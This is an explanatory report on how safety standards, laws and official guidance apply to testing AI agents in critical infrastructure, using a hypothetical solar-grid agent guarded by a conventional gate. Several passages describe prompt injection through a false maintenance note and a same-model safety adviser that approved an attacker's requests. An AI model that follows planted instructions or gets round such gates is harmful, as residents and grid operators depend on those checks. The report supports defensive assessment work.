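According to *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, the draft of part 1 sorts AI software into three technology classes. The draft covers class I software, which engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. It covers class II, which needs additional methods, only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III, for which no adequate methods exist.

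The draft does allow a SIL for the hardware that runs software of any class. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its agent runs on SIL-rated hardware, although the rating would not cover the caps the agent chooses.

Sovrano and Masetti expected IEC 61508 to change by 2024 and thought the new version would most likely allow AI in critical infrastructure. The change has taken longer, and the draft allows some AI but excludes most language models.

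Several other changes would help the utility assess its gate. According to IEC's summary of the software part, the new edition adds requirements on regression testing. The hardware part adds requirements on common-cause failures. New rules also cover the software tools that developers use, which would matter if a coding agent wrote the gate. Engineers have to consider deliberate attacks in their hazard analysis, but the standard refers them to IEC 62443 for the defences.

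### Where the solar agent falls in TR 5469

The three classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report combines the class of the technology with a usage level, which describes what the AI does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the solar utility |
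|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety system and can make its decisions | A neural network that approves caps in the gate |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model that looks for faults in the gate's meters |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety system | A coding agent that helps write the gate |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly | The solar agent |
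| D | Cannot affect a safety function, because engineers have separated and constrained it | An agent that summarises customers' complaints |

TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The solar agent does this because the gate has to stop each unsafe cap it requests. TR 5469 puts deep learning models in class II or III, and a large language model that reads open-ended text probably belongs in class III. According to TR 5469, no known methods reduce the risk enough for class III at any level from A1 to C. At level D, engineers can apply existing safety standards whatever the class.

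The utility would therefore like to move its agent from level C to level D, but its safety case does not yet show that the houses would stay safe however badly the agent behaved. The estimate of one uncorrected unsafe cap about every two years was based on only one request in 100 being unsafe. If all 9,200 daily requests were unsafe, a gate that missed 3 per cent would let 276 through, and controllers that failed one time in 1,000 would leave one uncorrected about every four sunny days. To reach level D, the utility would need much stronger protection that does not depend on the agent, most likely in the inverters.

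TR 5469 also requires training to finish during development at every level except D, where a model may keep learning in service. This requirement is consistent with the advice against continuous retraining in control rooms.

#### TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification with three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, the requirements cover AI inside a safety function, AI that helps develop one, and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The solar gate works in the last of these ways. BSI adds that the series discusses how security threats can affect safety.

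Among the standards now in preparation, TS 22440 is the closest match to the solar agent, but the utility cannot rely on it yet. Its examples were still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on 11 April 2026, and DIN lists the requirements as a project. The new IEC 61508 may therefore appear before the document it depends on for class II software. TS 22440 must also be used with a functional safety standard, so a vendor that cites only TS 22440 has left out part of the assessment.

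### Aviation: seven years of work on one standard

Aviation has tried harder than most sectors to fit machine learning into its safety rules. Developers of ordinary aircraft software follow DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. They can't trace a neural network this way because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

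SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. In December 2024 it published SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), a classification of AI techniques that covers air traffic management as well as aircraft but contains no safety guidance.

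The standard has two numbers, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. Once the standard is published, companies will be able to use it as evidence when they apply to an aviation authority for approval. A supplier that follows the standard will not have an approved system until the authority approves the product.

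The slides describe a standard for systems "implemented with machine learning". It would not cover Hawk or Falcon, the two agents that took the British trainee controllers' exam, because Hawk follows written rules and Falcon uses optimisation. Language models use machine learning but may not fit the standard either. The committee's classification concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, whereas developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of the gaps in how ED-324 covers reinforcement learning for mid-2027. It aims to finish reports on human factors and information security by the end of 2026.

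#### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance in a series of concept papers. Where engineers cannot trace requirements to code, EASA asks them to trace requirements to data, a method it calls learning assurance. Engineers first define the conditions in which the model should work. They then show that the training data cover those conditions, test the model on separate data, and verify that the installed model behaves like the trained one.

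Learning assurance, like AMLAS, would suit the solar utility's demand forecaster much better than the agent's rented language model. Engineers could not complete its first step for the language model, even with full access to the vendor's training data, because nobody can list the conditions in which a general-purpose model is supposed to work.

EASA also classifies AI by how independently it acts. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works with a person as a team, and level 3 AI acts much more independently. An agent that recommends caps would be at level 1, and one that sets them on 460 streets without waiting for an operator would be at or near level 3. The 2024 edition of the guidance covers levels 1 and 2. EASA took comments on a proposed third issue until 12 August 2026 and plans further work after a consolidation phase. The concept papers help applicants prepare evidence, but nobody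 issues certificates against them.

### Rail, nuclear and power

Railway engineers long used EN 50128 for software. Sovrano and Masetti describe it as a descendant of IEC 61508 that is just as rigid about AI. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and keeps the same general approach of specification, verification and independent assessment. For the most important safety software in nuclear power stations, engineers use IEC 60880. Sovrano and Masetti say that this standard also excludes AI at high integrity levels.

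These rules still allow AI outside the safety functions. Sovrano and Masetti give the example of a system that decides when to turn on the heaters that keep railway points from freezing. If it leaves a heater off, the points may freeze and delay trains, but the signalling system should still detect that the points have not moved into place and hold the signal at red. A railway could therefore introduce such an agent without putting any AI in the signalling, although it would need to check how often the agent's mistakes triggered this safeguard.

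In the power sector, the most useful standards for the solar street don't cover AI. IEEE 1547 in the United States and EN 50549 in Europe set the voltages at which a small generator must disconnect from the grid and how quickly it must do so. Laboratories test inverters against limits of this kind, so the utility can ask for a test certificate for each inverter model on its streets. These limits directly address physical harm, but they apply to the inverter, not to the software that sets its cap.

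### UL 4600 and autonomous products

UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case but does not require developers to specify everything the system will do. It lists the subjects the case must cover, such as machine learning, maintenance and foreseeable misuse. Developers must also choose measurements that would show, once the system is in use, whether a claim in the case is wrong. The solar utility's counts of near misses and refused requests would be good choices.

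Independent assessors can check whether a safety case conforms to the standard, but the standard sets no maximum failure rate or minimum amount of testing, so two conforming products may differ greatly in safety. The third edition dates from 2023. The standard's method suits a language-model agent better than tables of techniques do, but many of its detailed prompts concern roads and vehicles. It would work best for a utility as a checklist, because the people writing the safety case might find subjects in it that they had missed.

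### IEC 62443 and the industrial network

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems, with separate parts for operators, installers and equipment makers. The main parts are in force. An operator divides its network into zones of equipment with similar security needs and controls the connections, called conduits, between them. It gives each zone a target security level from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against specialists with extensive resources). This process produces a risk assessment, a network plan and tests of the controls. Independent bodies certify products and suppliers' development processes against parts of the series.

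On the solar network, the agent would be in one zone and the local controllers in another, with the gate on the only conduit between them. The standard would help the utility ensure that no forgotten account or maintenance link bypasses the gate. It would help much less against prompt injection, because a false maintenance note arrives through a permitted connection and the agent is allowed to read it. The attack can therefore succeed even when every access control works correctly.

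Security levels also describe the attacker rather than the damage. A zone can meet level 3 even if nobody has recorded the maximum voltage its equipment may supply to a house. The operator's risk assessment should consider physical consequences, but the operator has to supply the limits. IEC 61508 refers engineers to IEC 62443 for defences against attack, so someone at the utility has to copy the 440-volt limit from the safety team's files into the security team's.

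### ETSI's baseline for AI security

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in TS 104 223, which CISA and its partners name among the top technical standards in the field. They also list a guide to cyber security for AI and a report on securing the supply of data. ETSI has since turned the baseline into a European standard, EN 304 223.

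The European standard makes both the vendor and the utility responsible for testing. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* reports that AI systems must undergo security testing before release, and that operators should test them again before deployment. The tests cover manipulation and misuse, and ETSI encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells such tests, so it has a reason to emphasise testing. The division of work is still sensible, because the vendor cannot know what the utility's maintenance notes look like or who can edit them.

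Of the standards described here, EN 304 223 best fits the language-model part of the agent. An outside assessor can check the utility's test records against it, although ETSI does not issue certificates. Its weakness is that testers can define failure without considering physical effects. For example, a tester might report that the agent followed hidden instructions in 3 of 200 attempts and never revealed customers' data, without recording what happened to the voltage in those three attempts.

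### Certifying the organisation and testing the system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires policies, clear responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting problems. Organisations can be certified against it. Advai (2025), a company that tests AI, reports that a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, now sets requirements for the certification bodies.

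The certificate covers the organisation's procedures, so Advai is optimistic in expecting these audits to ensure rigorous testing of each system. A utility could keep its certificate while the solar agent repeatedly exceeded 440 volts, as long as staff recorded each case and followed the correction process. The standard applies to language-model agents as easily as to any other AI, mostly because it does not address how they work. It would still be useful to the solar utility, since an audit might reveal that nobody is responsible for telling the digital-twin team about changes to a tap changer.

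ISO and IEC are developing the 42119 series on AI testing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), a technical specification published in November, explains how to apply the established ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing series to AI. If the vendor and the utility both follow it, their test plans and reports should at least be comparable. It does not specify which difficult grid conditions to test or what voltage limit to apply.

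Part 7 will cover red-teaming. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025 and says its scope includes terminology, risks, attack routes, and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still lists it as an approved work item, which is an early stage of drafting. A company that offers red-teaming "to ISO standard" today is therefore probably referring to something else, and the utility should ask what that is.

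Part 8, also a draft, covers generative AI that takes text and returns text, and its methods will include red-teaming, according to ISO/IEC. That scope would suit the Californian agent that answers questions about operating procedures. It suits the solar agent less well because that agent's output is a command to equipment, and a tester who grades only the text may never find out what the command did.

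### The gap between the standards

Suppose a contractor with a valid account changes a cable's recorded resistance from 0.3 ohms to 0.2, perhaps on purpose. The agent requests a cap of 50 kilowatts. The gate calculates 439 volts and approves the request, but the voltage at the houses reaches about 451 volts before the inverters disconnect.

The utility's certificates could all still be valid after this failure. The gate met its specification, and the agent had no complete specification to check it against. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditor had confirmed that the utility has a procedure for updating records. The contractor's account had the right permissions under IEC 62443. The AI security testers had looked for hidden instructions, which a wrong number in a table does not contain. The third edition of IEC 61508 comes closest to covering the failure because it includes guidance on data-driven systems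 and the gate depends on data in the cable record, but an assessor would still have to think to ask who can edit that record.

CISA and its partners acknowledge part of this gap in their December 2025 guidance. They write that current international AI standards are broadly aligned with IT environments, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards OT requires. They also advise that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The solar agent follows that advice only if the gate and the inverters make the safety decisions. NIST is working on a profile for infrastructure operators (ANSI, *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026), but it will be guidance and not a standard.

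In the meantime, the utility can connect the standards itself by using the same definition of harm in every contract and test plan. For example, it could define harm as more than 440 volts at any house for over 60 seconds. The red team then has to report voltages as well as successful injections, and the security team has to identify which accounts could cause that harm, including those that can only edit records.

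| Part of the solar agent | Most useful standards | Independent certificate | What the utility has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | EN 304 223 for security, TS 42119-2 for test methods | None that shows its caps are safe | Tests on its own streets, scored by the true voltage |
| Tools and data | EN 304 223, IEC 62443 for access | For some products, but not for the accuracy of the data | Cable surveys, and a check on who can edit each source |
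| Gate and fallback | IEC 61508, with TS 22440 when it is ready | Yes, for IEC 61508 | Independent meters, and attacks adapted to the gate |
| Network | IEC 62443 | Yes, for products and suppliers | A physical limit on what each permitted command can do |
| Organisation | ISO/IEC 42001, with UL 4600 as a checklist for the safety case | Yes, for ISO/IEC 42001 | A named person who can refuse to put this agent into service |

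## What do laws, regulators and official guidance require?

A technical standard is compulsory only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Official guidance is not binding by itself, even when many agencies sign it. Much of the law that binds the solar utility doesn't mention AI. British electricity regulations, for example, allow at most 253 volts at an ordinary house, which is equivalent to about 438 volts between the phases of a three-phase cable. The solar street's invented limit is almost exactly the same. A utility that exceeds the legal limit has broken the rule whether an agent, a fixed program or an engineer chose the cap.

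### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding testing duties for some infrastructure AI. Most of these duties apply to the provider, usually the vendor, and fewer apply to the deployer, here the utility. A utility that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer.

The duties apply to high-risk systems. Point 2 of the Act's Annex III lists AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include sewage works, railways or air traffic control. The Act affects aviation indirectly, through aviation rules in which the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, widens that set of rules.

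#### Is the solar agent a safety component?

The July amendments also rewrote the definition of a safety component. An AI system now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for performance optimisation, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

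Some systems clearly qualify, such as AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, an example given on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. An agent that doses chlorine would also qualify, because a wrong dose can poison people.

The solar agent is harder to classify. Its vendor could describe it as an optimiser that saves solar power, and the provider decides a system's intended purpose. Its classification would then depend on what happens when it fails. Without the gate, a cap of 60 kilowatts puts 444 volts into the houses and can damage appliances. With the gate and the inverters working, most bad caps do no harm. The amended definition does not specify whether a provider may count other safeguards when judging the consequences of failure.

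Lawyers who read the Commission's draft guidelines in the spring interpreted the scope of the category differently. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls it a narrow gateway, and Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, reports that the category excludes functions that only inform or optimise. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the consequence-based test also covers systems that seem unrelated to safety.

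The solar agent is probably high-risk under the Act. Its safety case could not show that the houses would stay safe however badly the agent behaved, so the utility can hardly claim that a failure of the agent would pose no danger. The gate does more than the agent to protect the houses, but because it is an ordinary program, the Act would not cover it if a vendor sold it separately.

The Act is less clear about cyber security. Recital 55 of the original Act excludes components that serve only cyber security. But the amended text takes the consequences of failure into account, so it might now include an agent that isolates hacked controllers, because such an agent could cut off a town's water by mistake.

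#### Exemptions and linked agents

A provider can exempt a system listed in Annex III if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The provider judges this for itself, but it must document its reasons and register the system, and a national authority can ask to see the documentation.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would make it hard for agents to qualify for this exemption. An AI system that supplies general background information may count as preparatory, but one that produces a specific recommendation does not. An agent that proposes a 50-kilowatt cap for one street would therefore not qualify, even if an operator makes the decision.

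The European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A vendor therefore could not avoid the rules for high-risk systems by using one agent to forecast demand, a second to calculate voltages and a third to pick the cap.

The companion volume, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Both drafts predate the July amendments. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

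#### When the duties apply

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including infrastructure AI, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. So as of December 2026, no utility or vendor has to meet the Act's high-risk testing requirements for an infrastructure agent yet.

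The European Union cites late standards as one of the main reasons for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, once the EU has published the standard's reference. Without such a standard, each vendor must decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or robustness means for a grid agent. National authorities and assessment bodies were also late. The Commission has not yet published its guidance for providers on monitoring systems after sale. It must do so by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

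If a vendor has put at least one unit of a system into service before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For systems that public authorities will use, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and then change little. It may not help the solar vendor for long, because replacing the language model could well count as a significant change, and its customers would not want to stay on a 2027 model to avoid paperwork.

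#### What providers and utilities must do

From that date, the provider must test a high-risk system before sale against metrics and probability thresholds that it has set in advance. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds, so a provider could choose one unsafe cap in 100 or one in 10,000, as long as it can defend the choice as appropriate to the system's purpose.

The system must also be robust against errors, faults, and attempts to manipulate its data, model or inputs. Prompt injection fits that description, although the Act does not name it. The Act does not expressly require red-teaming for an infrastructure agent. It explicitly requires adversarial testing only from companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, and those companies test for broad dangers rather than local ones, such as the effect of a false maintenance note on one street.

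The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. But awareness may not be enough, since the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions would probably have said they knew AI could be wrong. The Act does not specifically require anyone to measure how many planted errors an operator catches.

The system must record events automatically, and the utility must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Six months is short for the solar utility, because an investigation in February might need the logs from the previous June. The utility must also follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk.

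Under the July amendments, when a utility turns a general AI product into a high-risk agent and so becomes its provider, the original supplier must share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the utility technical access for testing. A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system, so utilities should check for such a statement before building on a product.

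A vendor that tests a high-risk agent in real conditions before launch, even in a limited trial, also needs the national authority to approve its test plan. The trial can last up to six months and be extended once by the same length. A trial on five streets from April to September would just fit within the initial six-month limit.

#### Why vendors can assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Providers of infrastructure AI listed in Annex III do this check themselves. Of the uses on that list, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, known as a notified body.

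The EU limited outside assessment at first because it judged that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with this kind of AI. It has since created a code under which these certifiers, known as notified bodies, can register competence in emerging technologies, including agentic AI. But they would use the code for biometrics or regulated products, and an AI agent in the electricity system still does not need a notified body's assessment.

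Under self-assessment, the company with the most to gain from a sale decides whether the evidence is good enough. National authorities can inspect the file afterwards and order changes. When one company makes both the agent and the model, the EU's AI Office supervises most such systems, but national authorities remain responsible for those used in infrastructure.

### NIS2 and security testing

NIS2 is the EU's directive on the cyber security of essential services. It covers energy, transport, drinking water and waste water, including some services that the AI Act's list omits. Governments had to write it into national law by October 2024, so the solar utility may already have duties under it.

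The NIS2 directive requires organisations to manage risks from suppliers, plan for continuity, and have procedures for assessing whether their security measures work. The last duty is the basis for testing, but unlike the EU's financial rules, NIS2 does not require red-teaming or specify how often to test. A utility could satisfy it with a good penetration test that never sent the agent a false note. National authorities can be stricter by ordering security audits and scans, and they can inspect the most important organisations without waiting for an incident.

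NIS2 also requires managers to approve and oversee the security measures, and national law must allow for holding them liable. After a significant incident, the organisation has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month to send a final report. The directive's definition of an incident does not require an attacker, so an agent that cuts off supply by mistake could trigger these deadlines.

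### United States

There is no American equivalent of the AI Act for utilities. Binding rules depend on who runs the infrastructure and how large it is.

#### Federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, binds federal agencies. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used for safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams, electricity grids and traffic control.

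Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it in ways that reflect its expected real use. If the vendor will not share its code or model, the agency must test the system by sending queries and observing the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight with a suitable fail-safe. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named person accepts the risk.

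Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices and must stop using systems that do not meet them. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, for example if it would unacceptably impede critical operations, and can exempt small, short pilots.

The memorandum covers the FAA and federally owned power producers, but not a private or city-owned utility that buys the same software. Whether SMART counts as high-impact under the memorandum depends on how much controllers and planners rely on its predictions.

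#### Electricity reliability rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. A standard becomes binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it, and a violation can cost more than $1 million a day. None of these standards sets tests specifically for AI agents, but several would affect them.

The security standards apply to computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. For the more important of these systems, operators must assess vulnerabilities at least every 15 months. For the most important, they must also test software changes before installing them and actively probe for weaknesses at least every three years. The standards would clearly cover an agent that switches power lines. They probably would not cover the Californian agents that check maintenance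 requests for the next day, even though a bad entry can later cause problems in real-time operations.

Another standard requires certified people to fill control room positions responsible for key reliability tasks. An AI agent cannot be certified, so it can advise or assist the operator but cannot replace them.

The standards generally exclude local distribution, so they don't cover the solar street. State regulators and the utility's own engineers have to fill the gap. The rules for checking changes also suit installed software better than a model rented from a vendor. If the vendor replaces the model on its own servers, the utility's list of installed software may stay the same.

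#### NIST's infrastructure profile

On 7 April 2026 NIST announced a voluntary profile that would apply its general AI risk framework to infrastructure. The two-page *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a profile that would help operators choose risk management practices and turn them into specific requirements for vendors. Its topics include rigorous testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), resistance to attack, predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation.

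The first example is an AI agent that responds to cyber incidents by itself, within guardrails that have been tested. Others include robots with predictable fail-safe controllers, and optimisation systems that alert supervisors and keep partly working when conditions get worse. All three resemble the solar design, in which simple equipment limits what a less predictable system can do.

NIST's concept note contains no test methods or thresholds. In June, its *Concept Note* page still had only the note and a mailing list for people who wanted to contribute. A vendor that advertises compliance with the "NIST infrastructure profile" based on the note is claiming to meet requirements that the note does not contain.

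#### Auditors for AI companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, concerns the companies that make AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

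These commitments are voluntary and place no duty on utilities. An audit of the company behind the solar agent's model might still give the utility useful evidence, for example about how the company announces changes. It would not show whether the agent works with the gate and the cable records on a particular street.

### The two joint guidance documents

Security agencies from several countries have published two guidance documents that apply much more directly to the solar agent than most of the binding law does. CISA and its partners published the first in December 2025 for operators that add AI to OT. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published the second in May 2026 for organisations that use agents, mainly in office IT. It refers readers to the first document for OT. The first states that following it is voluntary, and the second offers recommendations.

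| | AI in OT, December 2025 | AI agents, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and require approval before high-impact actions |
| Testing | Start on test infrastructure, add realistic hardware, then test in production | Red-team in a sandbox, vary the agent's autonomy and tools, and test whether it can get around its safeguards |
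| Audit | Audit regularly or obtain proof that the vendor does, and log AI decisions | Keep unified logs that agents cannot alter, and have outsiders review privileged access |
| Fallback | Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | Stop and ask a person when uncertain, and keep a version to roll back to |

The two fallback approaches suit different settings. When an office agent stops and asks for help, someone usually loses an afternoon. A waterworks has to keep pumping, so the OT advice to return to ordinary automation is safer there. The solar agent should do both, by asking an operator for help while the inverters move to 20 kilowatts.

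CISA and its partners also want operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they buy AI. Their example is an imaginary company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company's targets are 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and a 10 per cent improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. Its safety and security requirements limit network use to 80 per cent of capacity, but they specify only that false alarms be "rare" and set no maximum for missed failures. A utility that copies the example should add a maximum, because a system could meet all three targets and still miss a failure that injures somebody.

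Some of the May guidance is weaker than earlier tests would justify. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and redundant agents to check one another's outputs, but in the nuclear control room tests, a safety adviser built on the same model sometimes approved the attacker's requests. The agencies also recommend several layers of control and human approval for high-stakes actions, so a utility that follows the whole document would not rely on a second agent alone.

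#### Low-risk tasks and actual plans

The May guidance acknowledges that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities", but advises organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Two of the agencies that co-wrote it are part of the US government. So is NIST, which wants its profile to give operators "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools". In 2025, China's energy regulator set a target of bringing at least five specialised large models into deep use in power, coal, oil and gas by 2027.

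The agencies do not define a low-risk task, but they tell organisations to classify each action by its likely impact and whether anyone can reverse it. Risk therefore depends on what an agent can do, not on the industry it works in. If the solar agent can choose only caps between 10 and 30 kilowatts on a street with a measured cable, its worst choice leaves the houses at about 439 volts, which many engineers would call low-risk. If it can choose 60 kilowatts, the houses depend on the gate, and calling the task low-risk is much harder to defend. A utility should therefore classify an agent by the worst action its permissions allow, even if the agent has never taken that action.

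The agencies advise organisations to start small and use continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more freedom. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that current evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". If validation is that difficult, good evaluation results for the agent are weak grounds for raising its limit from 30 to 60 kilowatts. The utility would do better to base that decision on tests of the gate and the inverters, whose behaviour it can check more reliably.

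Nobody inspects a utility for compliance with either guidance document, and a utility that ignores both faces no penalty under them. Guidance can still gain some legal force, because a utility can copy it into a contract, and a regulator or court may later ask why a company ignored well-known advice.

### The United Kingdom, Singapore and China

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's and leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators. The duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable is binding, as are security duties for large energy, water and transport operators. Guidance on using AI from Ofgem, the energy regulator, describes good practice but creates no new obligations. This approach suits unusual systems because the utility has to justify its own design, but it gives a small company little idea of how much testing is enough.

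Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives more specific advice on agents. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but the country's Cybersecurity Act legally requires owners of critical information infrastructure to assess risks every year and have an audit at least every two years. Such an audit could cover the solar agent's network without examining how the agent chooses caps.

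In China, too, the firmest duties concern security. Operators of critical information infrastructure must test and assess their networks at least once a year, themselves or through a specialist company, and fix any problems they find. The test would cover an AI agent on such a network, but the rule sets no separate standard for the agent's decisions.

### Nuclear regulators

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a set of joint principles published in 2024 by the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators, advises developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. A model that suggests when to inspect a pump and an agent that operates the pump therefore need different amounts of evidence, even if they use the same software.

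The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission outlined a scale of AI autonomy in its 2023 AI strategy, from AI that gives people insight, through AI that works alongside them and AI that makes decisions under human supervision, to fully autonomous operation. The Commission expected to scrutinize uses more closely the further along the scale they were.

These papers are guidance, but nuclear operators also have binding licences. In Britain, a licence holder must control any modification that could affect safety, and must support its operations with a safety case. The regulator can stop an agent from operating a reactor by rejecting the safety case, so it does not need an AI law to do so. In most countries, no regulator has that kind of power over the solar agent, which is one reason the utility has to find its own assessor.

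### Who tests, who checks and what happens after a failure?

| Rules | Who must test | Who checks | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The vendor, before sale | The vendor, then a national authority | Corrections or withdrawal, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| NIS2 | The utility, for security | A national authority | Incident reports, orders, and fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important operators |
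| M-25-21 | The federal agency | A reviewer inside the agency | The agency stops using a system that does not comply |
| NERC security standards | The grid operator | Regional auditors, NERC and FERC | Required repairs and financial penalties |
| Joint guidance | The utility, if it chooses | Nobody | No penalty |

The fines shown are maximums, and for large companies the higher of the two amounts applies. Only the rules in the first and third rows require AI-specific testing. NIS2 and the NERC standards require organisations to test security, so an agent that confuses two streets when no one is attacking it could still pass.

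Reporting duties also depend on what happened. Under the AI Act, a vendor will have to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, and most other serious incidents within 15 days. If the solar agent burns out the appliances in three houses, someone must first decide whether the damage counts as serious harm to property.

Reporting rules are looser for near misses. NIS2 lets organisations report them voluntarily. American grid operators must report attempts to break into the systems that NERC's security standards cover, even when the attempts fail. So if an attacker gets an agent on a covered system to request a dangerous action and the gate blocks it, the operator may have to tell the authorities. If the agent requests the same action by its own mistake and the gate blocks it, those security rules do not require a report.
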